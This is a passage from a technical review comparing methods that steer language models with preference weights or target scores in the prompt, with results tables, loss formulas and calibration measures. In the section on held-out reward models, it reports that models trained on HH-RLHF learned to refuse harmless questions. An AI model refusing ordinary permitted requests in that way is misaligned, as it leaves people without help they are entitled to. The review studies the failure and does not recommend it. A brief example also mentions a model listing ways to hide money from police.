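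In a separate steering analysis of two of the trained models, Wang and colleagues replaced the predicted scores with either the same value for every objective or the measured scores from the dataset. The table also includes results for Rewards-in-Context with the same base models. "All low" means 0.2 or 0.25, depending on the dataset.

| Model and dataset | Rewards-in-Context | All low | All at 1.0 | Measured scores | Predicted scores |
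|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HH-RLHF | 48.6 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 54.1 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, UltraFeedback | 32.3 | 33.6 | 32.1 | 34.8 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HelpSteer2 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 54.8 | 53.8 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, HH-RLHF | 44.7 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 51.2 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3 4B, UltraFeedback | 33.8 | 38.8 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, HelpSteer2 | 36.6 | 34.0 | 48.4 | 47.4 | 53.2 |

Most of the improvement over Rewards-in-Context does not depend on predicting scores for each prompt. On HH-RLHF, setting every number to 1.0 gives 5.6 of the 5.9 points gained with Llama and 6.8 of the 7.2 gained with Qwen. The rest of the training procedure, such as the choice of responses or the joint loss, must explain most of the gain on that dataset.

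Predictions helped more on HelpSteer2, where they beat the uniform setting of 1.0 by 3.5 and 4.8 points. But HelpSteer2's five attributes include verbosity and complexity, and requesting the maximum of both is a poor way to get a good answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, NVIDIA's standard setting for HelpSteer2 is 0.5 for those two and 1 for the other three, very close to the published prediction above. Wang and colleagues did not test this fixed setting, so the predictions' advantage may come from a sensible default rather than from adapting to each prompt.

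The measured scores come from the same source as the scores in training, so a mismatch cannot affect them. They still did worse than a uniform 1.0 in five of the six comparisons. This is not a fault in the model, because when a measured score is low, a model that follows its prompt should write a worse answer and lose more often. We therefore cannot tell from win rates whether the mismatch causes poor control.

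Wang and colleagues also did not test the numbers for their original purpose. They gave all objectives the same score in every fixed setting, so they never requested a trade-off, and they did not compare the scores they requested with the scores they obtained. They acknowledge that joint training may disturb the Pareto front when a user enters scores, and describe their method as a separate direction rather than a replacement for methods that approximate the front. They did not ask any users to enter scores, which would have shown how large the mismatch is in practice.

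Liu and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that adapting to the prompt can improve answers. Their Preference Orchestrator predicts weights instead of scores. Using reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback, they compared equal weights for all prompts with weights predicted for each prompt. The predicted weights raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from 44.2 to 63.5 per cent and the MT-Bench score from 7.20 to 7.93. These results also measure general quality, so they support predicted weights as a default for people who express no preference. Someone who wants a shorter or more cautious answer than usual still needs a way to ask for it. A developer could show users the predicted scores as a realistic starting point and let them adjust one.

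## Training with reward feedback after or instead of supervised fine-tuning

UC-MOA and Self-Guided Alignment change what the prompt contains but keep the supervised loss, which has no term for how well a response matches the numbers in the prompt. Other research groups add one by scoring responses against those weights or target scores and training the model to favour the responses that fit better, either after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or instead of it. Most of these groups also reran Rewards-in-Context as a baseline, so their papers contain much of the independent evidence about SFT.

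### What the supervised loss leaves out

Suppose a training prompt requests a helpfulness of 8, and the response is answer A from the carpet example. SFT raises A's probability and, because probabilities add up to one, lowers the probability of the other answers. How much each one drops doesn't depend on how far it misses the request. If answer B, with a helpfulness of 6, and answer C, with a helpfulness of 2, were equally likely before, they lose the same amount of probability.

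The numbers also have little effect on the loss. If a label has K equally common values, knowing it can lower the average loss per response by at most log K nats. For the 6,561 pairs of scores in Rewards-in-Context, that is 8.8 nats. A 128-token response with an average loss of 1 nat per token has a total loss of 128 nats, so a model that didn't use the numbers would have a loss at most 7 per cent higher. With five levels of a single quality, the limit is just over 1 per cent.

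A designer can supply the missing signal by comparing two responses to the same preference weights and training the model towards the one that fits them better. The designer can also compare how likely the model is to give the same response under different weights.

### Controllable Preference Optimization: penalising distance from the request

Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Preference Optimization*, kept the supervised stage and added a second stage that trains on preference pairs. In the supervised stage, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B with the usual SFT loss on 114,000 examples, of which 60,000 were ordinary conversations. The rest had tags in the prompt, such as "Helpfulness: 5", that stated target scores for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness or a combination of these.

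The second stage needs a rule for deciding which of two responses is better for a given request. Guo and colleagues score each response as

R = ω₁g₁ + … + ω_m g_m,

where gᵢ = −λᵢ|pᵢ − cᵢ| if the prompt requests a level cᵢ for objective i, and gᵢ = pᵢ if it does not. Here pᵢ is the response's rating, ωᵢ is the objective's weight and λᵢ sets how heavily a miss counts. The developers fix ω and λ before training (at one third and 0.5), and the prompt contains neither.

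For example, suppose two objectives have equal weights, and a user requests a helpfulness of 2 and leaves honesty open. A response rated 2 for helpfulness and 4 for honesty scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.0. A response rated 5 on both scores 0.5 × (−0.5 × 3) + 0.5 × 5 = 1.75. The first response scores higher although it is rated lower on both qualities. If λ were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the second would score higher, at 2.05.

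The training then uses the DPO loss with the tags c in the prompt,

L = −log σ(β log [p(y⁺ | c, x) / p₀(y⁺ | c, x)] − β log [p(y⁻ | c, x) / p₀(y⁻ | c, x)]),

where y⁺ is the response with the higher R, y⁻ is the other one, p₀ is a frozen copy of the model from the supervised stage, and β controls how far the model may drift from that copy. A response that misses the request now loses probability because it misses. But the 120,000 pairs come from existing answers by other models, so this stage penalises misses in the dataset rather than the model's own.

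### Requested and obtained levels, before and after

Guo and colleagues tested each objective separately, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. They used MT-Bench for helpfulness and a set of questions that tend to provoke false statements for honesty. For comparison, they also ran plain DPO, without the distance penalty, after the supervised stage.

| Level requested | Helpfulness, SFT stage only | Helpfulness, plain DPO added | Helpfulness, full method | Honesty, SFT stage only | Honesty, plain DPO added | Honesty, full method |
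|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 6.46 | 1.29 | 8.02 | 8.30 | 5.36 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 6.53 | 2.12 | 8.02 | 8.07 | 6.86 |
| 3 | 6.11 | 6.51 | 5.33 | 7.96 | 8.50 | 6.32 |
| 4 | 6.50 | 6.81 | 6.87 | 8.26 | 8.56 | 8.34 |
| 5 | 6.63 | 6.83 | 6.92 | 8.54 | 8.78 | 8.80 |

SFT alone gave limited control over helpfulness, with a spread of 2.15 points, and very little over honesty, with a spread of 0.52. The full method increased these spreads to 5.63 and 3.44. For harmlessness, which has only two levels, it increased the spread from 1.2 to 6.1.

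Plain DPO almost erased the control that SFT had established, cutting the helpfulness spread to 0.37. This makes sense if the better answer in a pair wins regardless of the tag, because the model then learns to ignore the tag. Ordinary preference training after fine-tuning on conditioned prompts is therefore likely to remove much of the control.

Most of the added spread comes from worse answers. The second stage lowered helpfulness by 3.19 points at level 1 and raised it by 0.29 at level 5. The distance penalty favors a poor answer when the prompt requests one, though few users want an unhelpful assistant. Helpfulness also changes unevenly across levels, with more than half of the change between levels 2 and 3 and almost none between levels 4 and 5. Honesty falls between levels 2 and 3.

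The paper's headline result is an average score of 7.69 over helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each quality's score comes from a different setting, the one with that quality's tag at 5, and no single setting averaged close to 7.69.

| Tag at 5 | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Honesty | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
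| Harmlessness | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |

The best of these averages only equals that of Curry-DPO, a baseline without tags. Requesting harmlessness also lowered helpfulness on harmless questions by three points, which is a large side effect. Tags can be combined, and the paper gives an encouraging example in which the model is asked how to hide money from the police. It listed offshore accounts and shell companies when the prompt requested 5 for helpfulness and honesty. When the prompt also requested 5 for harmlessness, the model refused and suggested legal ways to protect savings. The averages for combined tags would have been more informative than the composite.

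### MO-ODPO: comparing the model's own answers

Fixed preference pairs become less relevant as the model changes, so *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) has the model generate the pairs itself. The method, MO-ODPO, uses weights rather than target scores. It starts from an instruction-tuned model and adds no supervised stage.

For each prompt, the procedure draws weights from a Dirichlet distribution, rounds them to one decimal place and writes them in front of the prompt, as in `Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2`. The model generates two responses. Reward models score both, and the response with the higher weighted sum of scores becomes the preferred response, y⁺, in the DPO loss.

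Suppose the two responses score (0.7, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.7) on two objectives whose weights sum to 1. The first response has the higher weighted sum when the weight on the first objective is above 0.6, and the second has it when that weight is below 0.6. The same pair therefore trains the model in opposite directions on either side of 0.6, which teaches it how the weights should change its response. If one response is better on both objectives, it has the higher sum at every weight, so the pair doesn't teach the model how to use the weights.

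Gupta and colleagues trained two small versions of Google's PaLM 2 to answer questions from HH-RLHF and to summarise Reddit posts. In both tasks and at both sizes, MO-ODPO's front Pareto-dominated those of Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and reinforcement learning with weights in the prompt. Averaging the parameters of two specialists trained with online DPO gave a wider front but worse trade-offs in the middle. When Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged 1,000 responses at weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the reverse, MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15 percentage points higher than those of the other methods. All eleven weight settings tested also occurred in training, so the results do not cover new weights.

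After one pass through the summarisation data, MO-ODPO scored higher than Rewards-in-Context, which uses SFT, but its front was narrow and widened with more training. Rewards-in-Context had a well-spread front early and then stopped improving. This fits the expectation, from the section on Conditional Language Policy, that a supervised model should start using the weights in the prompt sooner. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the plateau may be due to the nature of SFT.

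### Collapse depends on which weights come up in training

Gupta and colleagues found two kinds of collapse when they varied the Dirichlet parameter. In the assistant task, drawing mostly extreme weights produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. In summarisation, drawing mostly balanced weights produced summaries that clustered around a single point on the front. The best settings were 1.0 for the assistant and 0.7 for summaries. They conclude that a suitable choice easily avoids collapse, but a developer has to find it by trial and error for each pair of objectives. They also acknowledge that weights in the prompt can guide the outcome but don't guarantee it.

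When Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO on Llama 2 7B, its fronts stayed collapsed through four epochs, even after they searched over learning rates, Dirichlet parameters and β. They trained only low-rank adapters, whereas the original work trained the whole network. They call the collapse a property of their setting and suggest that the method depends on how steerable the model already is. If both responses to a prompt are alike, the weights rarely change which one scores higher.

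Adapters alone do not explain the failure. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) used adapters of the same rank on Alpaca 7B and Qwen3 8B, and MO-ODPO was the strongest of its baselines. Training began with a supervised stage, which in one of the two tasks served mainly to get the model used to prompts containing weights. The paper's version of MO-ODPO may also differ from the original. In its formula, each objective has its own comparison, and the weights apply to the losses rather than to the scores. At equal weights, a pair on which two objectives disagree then favours neither response, whereas Gupta's rule would favour the response with the higher total score.

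### Lowering a response's probability under other weights

Xie and colleagues found that scores at different weights overlapped heavily even with MO-ODPO. Their method, MI-EPO, adds a training term that compares different weights for the same response, instead of different responses. After the model generates a response y at weights w, the procedure draws other weights w′ at random and lowers the probability of y given w′ relative to its probability given w. A model that ignored the weights would give y the same probability in both cases, so it could not satisfy this term.

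The term can also penalise correct behaviour. In the three-candidate example from the section on Directional Preference Alignment, one response is best for every weight between 0.25 and 0.75. If the model gives that response at 0.7 and the procedure then draws 0.3, training makes the response less likely at 0.3, where it is still the best one. The procedure draws the second weight at random, regardless of how far it is from the first.

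Xie and colleagues tested the method on a safety task with Alpaca and an assistant task with Qwen3. Both tasks involve a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. The last measure in the table describes how much the scores of individual responses vary when the weights stay the same. It is the determinant of the scores' covariance matrix at each weight setting, averaged over settings.

| Method | Safety: hypervolume | Safety: average weighted sum | Safety: variation | Assistant: hypervolume | Assistant: average weighted sum | Assistant: variation |
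|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 1.19 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.13 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 1.05 |
| MO-ODPO | 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 1.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| MI-EPO | 2.70 | 1.01 | 0.29 | 1.98 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Rewards-in-Context's scores varied widely at a fixed request, with variations of 0.89 and 1.05. Ideal training on scored responses would bring the variation close to zero, because the model would produce only responses with the requested scores. If Xie and colleagues normalised the test scores in the same way as their training scores, two unrelated scores would have a variation of about 1 over the whole dataset. The numbers in the prompt would then be of very little use for predicting the scores of any single response, even if the averages moved in the right direction. Some of the variation may come from unreachable targets, since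 the method's usual formula requests the maximum on both objectives at equal weights.

### MOC: weights as targets for the average score

He and colleagues call their method MOC. As described in the opening section, it penalises the squared distance between the average scores and the weights, using reinforcement learning. The full objective is

c₁ × (weighted sum) − c₂ × max(0, squared distance − φ),

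where φ is a tolerance within which the penalty disappears. The training procedure recalculates c₁ and c₂ at each step, looking for an update that improves both parts at once. An approximation spares it a separate pass through the network for every objective.

MOC ordered all eleven settings correctly on both pairs of objectives. On harmlessness and helpfulness, its hypervolume was 10.2, against 9.3 for Rewards-in-Context and 8.9 for Rewarded Soups. Its lead was much larger on humour and helpfulness, at 14.2 against 6.7 and 6.1. It also showed no obvious loss of quality or order on four random sets of weights absent from training. This tests interpolation, because training included both extremes, but neither the MO-ODPO paper nor the Directional Preference Alignment paper reports a test that goes this far.

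The same experiments are fairly favourable to SFT. On harmlessness and helpfulness, Rewards-in-Context was the most varied of the baselines, with an average distance between settings of 1.36, compared with 1.11 for separate reinforcement learning runs and 1.02 for Rewarded Soups. The distance for MOC was 1.60. He and colleagues graded everything with the reward models used in training, which matters for the regrading described below.

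### MAESTRO: more training where the model does worst

Lee and colleagues adjust the Dirichlet distribution during training because it otherwise needs tuning for each task. In their method, MAESTRO (October 2026), the prompt states the weights in ordinary words: "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." It then briefly describes each objective and instructs the model to favour those with higher weights. Reinforcement learning then maximises the weighted sum at the stated weights.

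What is new is a second player, the adversary, which controls the Dirichlet parameters α₁ and α₂. Both start at 1, which makes all weights equally likely. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Draw weights for eight prompts and generate a response to each.
2. Convert the scores on each objective into approximate ranks within the batch, and take their weighted sum, R.
3. Multiply each αᵢ by exp(−ηgᵢ), where gᵢ is the average of (R − R̄) × (log wᵢ − E[log wᵢ]), R̄ is the mean of R, E is the expected value under the current distribution, and η is 0.1.
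4. Draw weights for 64 prompts from the new distribution and update the model.

At the start, E[log wᵢ] is −1 for both objectives. For a response generated at equal weights, log wᵢ = log 0.5 = −0.69, so the second factor is +0.31 for both. If that response ranks below average, both parameters rise, and balanced weights are drawn more often. If responses do badly when harmlessness has a high weight, the harmlessness parameter rises relative to the other, which raises the harmlessness weights in later draws.

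However, the adversary favors weights where the model scores low, whether or not the model can improve there. In the carpet example, a perfect model gets a weighted sum of 8 at either extreme and 5.5 at equal weights, so the adversary would keep returning it to equal weights even though it could not improve there. Lee and colleagues describe the update as a heuristic rather than an exact solution of their minimax problem, and judge it by its results.

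In an ablation, the same model was trained with three fixed distributions of weights. The distribution concentrated on balanced weights did best of the three on the pair harmlessness and helpfulness, but it did worst on humour and helpfulness, where the model collapsed. MAESTRO matched or beat all three on both pairs. Gupta's results also suggest that no fixed distribution suits every pair of objectives.

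### How the worst-served weight fares

Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with five random seeds and tested eleven weight settings. Besides hypervolume and the average weighted sum, they report the lowest weighted sum across the settings and the gap between the highest and lowest. The table gives the results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. Bone Soups is a variant of Rewarded Soups that trains its specialist models on uneven blends of the rewards.

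| Method | Hypervolume | Average weighted sum | Worst-served weight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 2.03 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | 2.00 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 2.16 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 1.25 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.16 |

A model can have a small gap because it ignores the weights. In the carpet example, a model that always gives answer B has weighted sums between 5 and 6, a gap of 1, while the perfect model has a gap of 2.5. The perfect model's weighted sum at the worst-served weight is only half a point higher (5.5 against 5), but its average is 1.2 points higher (6.7 against 5.5). Lee and colleagues also warn against judging a model by the gap alone.

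Adding the last two columns gives the weighted sum at the best-served weight, which is 1.92 for MAESTRO, 2.19 for Rewards-in-Context and 2.41 for Bone Soups. MAESTRO therefore scored a little lower than the other methods where they were strongest, but higher by a larger margin where they were weakest. Rewards-in-Context is uneven, giving some users a better result than MAESTRO would and others hardly anything.

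The difference was larger on humour and helpfulness. The worst-served weight scored 1.08 with MAESTRO, against −0.05 with Rewards-in-Context. MAESTRO's hypervolume was 8.87 against 4.55, its average weighted sum was 1.51 against 0.90, and its gap was 1.11 against 2.31. On summaries, the difference disappeared. MAESTRO's hypervolume of 1.48 matched that of Bone Soups, its average weighted sum of 0.60 ranked third, and its worst-served weight (−0.28) scored slightly below that of Rewards-in-Context (−0.24). The two reward models for this task order responses almost independently, so an adversary has less of a trade-off to exploit.

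MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 20.12 for Rewards-in-Context, but its figure probably leaves out the supervised fine-tuning that comes before reinforcement learning. Eleven separate runs took 101.94 hours and the two runs for Rewarded Soups took 18.53. Both average 9.27 hours per run, and the averages would differ if the totals included a shared first stage. Rewards-in-Context has no such stage in Yang's design because it starts from the original model, so MAESTRO's real saving may be smaller.

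### What the prefix contributes

Lee and colleagues removed the descriptions of the objectives from the prompt but kept the sentence with the percentages. The front then lost coverage at the extremes, especially for humour and helpfulness. The descriptions evidently help, perhaps because the one for humour specifies brief, casual replies with playful asides. The test did not remove the weights, so it doesn't measure how much of the behaviour depends on them.

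Another experiment gives better evidence that the model responds to the preferences stated in its prompt. A model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness was given prompts about humour and helpfulness, and a model trained on humour and helpfulness was given prompts about harmlessness and helpfulness. Without further training, the models traced most of a front, covering 4 to 5 times the range of the ordinary fine-tuned model given the same prompts. Lee and colleagues conclude that MAESTRO learns a general ability to act on stated preferences.

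The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because helpfulness belongs to both pairs. A model that had learned only to follow the helpfulness percentage could still cover much of the range, since less helpful answers in this data tend to score higher for humour. Training on harmlessness and helpfulness and then testing on a pair such as humour and formality would be a cleaner test. Still, the ordinary model barely responded to the same instructions, so the training clearly taught the model something that plain fine-tuning had not.

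### Regrading with held-out reward models

The regrading mentioned in the section on Rewards-in-Context is the most important result for SFT. Lee and colleagues used two held-out reward models to rescore the responses that each method had already generated for harmlessness and helpfulness. MAESTRO stayed ahead on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF, while Rewards-in-Context, in their word, collapsed on both. They explain that a model trained on the target values of particular reward models reproduces those models' behaviour, and so depends on them more than the other methods do.

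The explanation is plausible. If the training scorer and the held-out scorer have a correlation of 0.5, responses two standard deviations above average on the first will average only one standard deviation above on the second. Even perfect conditioning would then produce a much smaller front after regrading with the held-out scorer.

But that argument applies to reinforcement learning too, arguably with more force, since reinforcement learning searches for responses that the training scorer rates highly. It is therefore surprising that those methods held up. One possible reason is the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model, which limits how far they can exploit a scorer's mistakes. Another is that Rewards-in-Context requests very high scores. Few training responses have such scores, and scoring errors will be common among those that do.

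The word "collapse" could also mislead here, because Lee and colleagues describe a front that moved inwards, which means worse scores. They publish the regrading as graphs without numbers, so readers cannot check the spread between weight settings or the uncertainty over seeds. A model could follow the weights and still write answers that a new scorer rates poorly. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the responses are poor than that they don't depend on the prompt.

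Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails the clean comparison of the two datasets, because its prompts are harmful and a refusal is appropriate. On HH-RLHF, the models trained with every method learned to refuse harmless questions, such as the yogurt question from the opening section. The training scorer rewards these refusals and the held-out scorer penalises them, so all the fronts get worse at high harmlessness weights.

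On BeaverTails, however, Rewards-in-Context may have been at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues kept Yang and colleagues' 20,000 offline training steps but used 30,000 examples instead of about 160,000. With the same batch size, the model would see each example more than five times as often, which encourages it to memorise the labels, including their errors. Lee and colleagues searched over learning rates for Panacea and MO-ODPO and compared MAESTRO with Bone Soups at three learning rates, but they report no such search for Rewards-in-Context. Nothing suggests that they weakened it deliberately, but they had no reason to look for its best settings. Overuse of a small dataset would not explain the inward shift on HH-RLHF, where the data are as plentiful as in the original work, but the harmlessness scorer for that dataset is faulty.

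Xie's rerun is further evidence that the amount of data matters. With 8,000 examples, Rewards-in-Context had a smaller hypervolume than Rewarded Soups on both two-objective tasks. It also had a smaller hypervolume in Lee's rerun with 30,000 examples, but it had the better front in Yang's original work with 160,000. The studies also used different models and prompts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

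No other group has regraded Rewards-in-Context with held-out reward models. The closest check is Gupta's evaluation with Gemini as a judge, in which MO-ODPO beat Rewards-in-Context by at most 15 points, a clear but moderate margin. A simple further test would be to score the training responses with the held-out reward models. If responses labelled as both helpful and harmless received mediocre scores, the labels would be at fault, and better reward models might fix the supervised method without reinforcement learning.

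## Direct tests of whether output matches the requested level

A calibration test must compare the requested change with the change obtained on a common scale. Few experiments so far do this. Kendall's tau, for example, measures only order. To calculate it, He and colleagues measured the angle of each pair of average scores from a fixed point, ranked the weight settings by that angle, and compared the ranking with the order of the weights.

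Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked general-purpose language models to rewrite texts, for example to make a news story harder to read and slightly shorter, and directly measured how much the texts changed. The models had not been trained on weights or target scores, and their instructions were in ordinary words. The results therefore describe the kind of model that fine-tuning starts from, and cannot show how well fine-tuning on weights works.

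### Four qualities with fixed formulas

When a reward model scores the output, a gap between the requested level and the score may come from an error in the reward model's scoring. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing four qualities that a program can calculate from the text.

| Quality | Based on | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty (US school grade) | words per sentence, syllables per word | 2.8 | 12.9 |
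| Formality | nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles against pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Variety of vocabulary | how soon words start to repeat | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

They collected 8,303 texts from news sites, Reddit, novels and summaries of television episodes. On each scale, 0 and 1 mark the ends of the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of these texts. Each text is a point with four coordinates, one for each scale.

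The formulas are consistent, but they capture only part of what people mean by a word like "formal". Chang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B judge which of two versions of a text had more of each quality. Its judgments agreed with the formulas 84 per cent of the time for length, but only 73 per cent for formality and 67 per cent for vocabulary. A rewrite can therefore follow an instruction in the everyday sense and still miss the target.

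The main test used 64 source texts, sampled to cover the four scales more evenly than the full collection does. For each text, Chang and colleagues generated 32 targets by choosing three of the four qualities at random, moving each one up or down by 0.1 to 0.7, and keeping the fourth unchanged. This sampling gives similar weight to requests that are common in real use, such as for a longer, more formal text, and rare ones, such as for a shorter, more formal text.

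The prompt used "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5, and no modifier in between. These words do not give an exact target, so Chang and colleagues grouped requested and obtained changes into the same ranges before calculating the errors.

### Splitting the error into two parts

Let z₀ be the position of the source text, z* the requested position and ẑ the position of the rewrite. The steering error is the distance from the rewrite to the target, ‖z* − ẑ‖. Chang and colleagues split it into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it. If u is the vector of length 1 that points from z₀ to z*, then

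miscalibration = |(z* − ẑ) · u| / ‖z* − z₀‖,

side effects = ‖(z* − ẑ) − [(z* − ẑ) · u] u‖ / ‖ẑ − z₀‖.

The first formula divides by the size of the change requested, and the second divides by the size of the change obtained. The paper calls the second measure orthogonality.

Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.4 and a formality of 0.4, and the user wants difficulty raised to 0.8 with no change in formality. The rewrite has a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.55. It misses the target by 0.2 on difficulty and 0.15 on formality, so the steering error is √(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.25. The miscalibration is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, because the model made half of the requested change in difficulty. The rewrite is also a distance of 0.25 from the source, and its formality changed by 0.15 when no change was requested, so the side-effects score is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6.

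The side-effects score is the sine of the angle between the requested movement and the actual movement, so it ranges from 0 to 1. A model that copies the source text unchanged has no side effects and a miscalibration of 1.

The name "side effects" is slightly misleading when a request covers several qualities. If the user asks for equal increases in difficulty and formality, and the model raises only difficulty, it has changed nothing the user wanted to keep. Yet the change is 45 degrees away from the requested direction, which gives a score of 0.71. The main test always requested three changes at once, so its scores combine unwanted changes with requested changes made in the wrong proportions.

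### Results for 16 models

Chang and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. GPT-4.1 had the lowest median steering error, 0.429, and Llama 3.3 70B had 0.452. Choosing the level of each quality at random would give 0.770.

Larger models were better calibrated. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of the remaining miscalibration may come from the wording, since a model cannot infer from the word "slightly" that it means less than a fifth of the scale.

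Side effects were severe in every model, and larger and newer models did little better. Llama 3.3 70B had the best median, 0.718, which means that at least half of its rewrites moved in a direction 46 degrees or more from the one requested. Moving in random directions in four dimensions would give a median of about 0.91. The newest models in the test date from spring 2025, so these figures may not hold for current ones.

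### Requests that go against the usual correlations

Texts that are hard to read also tend to be formal. When Chang and colleagues requested a change in reading difficulty but not in formality, Llama 3.3 70B's rewrites tended to become more formal as a side effect of becoming harder to read.

The same tendency makes it harder to obtain two changes in opposite directions. The model's median steering error was 0.535 for such requests and 0.404 when both changes went in the same direction. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models tested showed the same pattern.

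A writer can in principle vary reading difficulty and formality separately, because difficulty depends on the length of words and sentences while formality depends on parts of speech. Short sentences full of nouns, for example, can be both easy and formal. In a further analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, Chang and colleagues removed the effects of the source text and the instruction. Several of the correlations found among the source texts reversed, so the source texts alone don't explain why the qualities vary together. The model's training data still might, and SFT on scored responses would have the same problem with combinations that are rare in its data.

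### Better wording and repeated attempts

Chang and colleagues tried several prompts with Llama 3.1 8B. They added specific editing advice, asked the model to plan its edits first, told it to change nothing else, or gave the desired levels on a scale from 1 to 10. The scale is closest to the numerical prompts in this field, but they give no separate figure for it and report only that it was among the changes that brought minor improvements.

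Adding editing advice and dropping the instruction to change nothing else lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, the largest reported improvement. Side effects stayed high under every wording, although that instruction reduced them somewhat. All these tests used an 8-billion-parameter model, and a larger one might make better use of a numerical scale.

Generating several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the target worked better. With four attempts, Llama 3.1 8B had a steering error of 0.404 and a side-effects score of 0.673, both better than any of the 16 models achieved in one attempt. The model could therefore produce better rewrites but rarely did so on the first attempt. Doubling the number of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031, so improving control this way takes a lot of computation.

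### Training a model to reduce the error

Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B on the steering error itself. For each request, the model generated 64 rewrites and learned from the eight closest to the target and the eight furthest from it. They limited this experiment to reading difficulty and formality, and each training request changed only one of the two. The table gives averages for 1,024 requests on texts not used in training.

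| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full error reduced miscalibration by 70 per cent, a large gain. Side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. (The paper's text describes a fall to 0.121, but the table gives that figure for the best of 128 attempts.)

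The untrained model's side-effects score is low partly because it left some texts unchanged. It copied the source text word for word in 13 per cent of cases, and its average miscalibration was 0.986, close to the 1 it would have scored by copying every text. After training, the model stopped copying and made much larger changes with about the same level of side effects, so the side-effects scores alone understate the improvement.

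The last two rows show why the two measures should be used together. Training on miscalibration alone more than doubled side effects. Training on side effects alone nearly eliminated them, but the rewrites were, on average, further from the target than the source texts.

Avoiding one side effect can also cause another. In one example, the trained model made a text less formal by adding fillers such as "totally" and "like". This lowered its formality by 17 points, as requested, but lengthened the average sentence from 23 to 33 words and raised the reading level from grade 9.9 to 12.6.

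Chang and colleagues also tested requests to change both qualities, which the training had not included. Before training, the average side-effects score was 0.216 for changes in the same direction and 0.330 for changes in opposite directions. After training, the scores were 0.322 and 0.317. Chang and colleagues interpret the smaller gap as a sign that the model controls the qualities more independently. However, the gap closed mainly because side effects increased for changes in the same direction, and they barely decreased for changes in opposite directions.

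### Applying the measures to a fine-tuned model

The papers on the systems described earlier do not report these two measures, but the published helpfulness results for Controllable Preference Optimization allow a rough estimate of miscalibration. If the requested levels (1 to 5) map linearly onto GPT-4's grades (1 to 10), lowering the request from 5 to 1 should lower the grade by 9 points. The spread was 2.15 points after the supervised stage, which gives a miscalibration of 0.76, and 5.63 points with the full method, which gives 0.37.

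On the same assumption, each step should change the grade by 2.25 points. With the full method, the step from 5 to 4 had a miscalibration of 0.98, and the step from 3 to 2 overshot by 43 per cent. The sweep graded only helpfulness, so it did not measure side effects.

Weights are harder to test than levels because they don't specify a target. A tester could instead use the best attainable result at each setting as the target. In the carpet example from the opening section, the best answer at a helpfulness weight of 0.8 is A, which scores 8 for helpfulness and 2 for humour. At equal weights, the best answer is B, which scores 6 and 5. A model that follows the change in weights should therefore lose 2 points of helpfulness and gain 3 of humour. If it switches from A to E, which scores 4 and 6, it has overshot the target. Its miscalibration is 0.54 and its side-effects score is 0.20.

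This method fails when the best answer is the same at both weights. Weights of 0.65 and 1.0 both select A, so the correct change is zero, and calculating miscalibration would require dividing by zero. The tester also needs to know the best attainable results and, for a language model, must estimate them from many samples. A new answer, unlike a rewrite, has no source text to compare against, so the tester needs another reference point, such as the model's answer at equal weights.

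### A retest of SteerLM-style prompts

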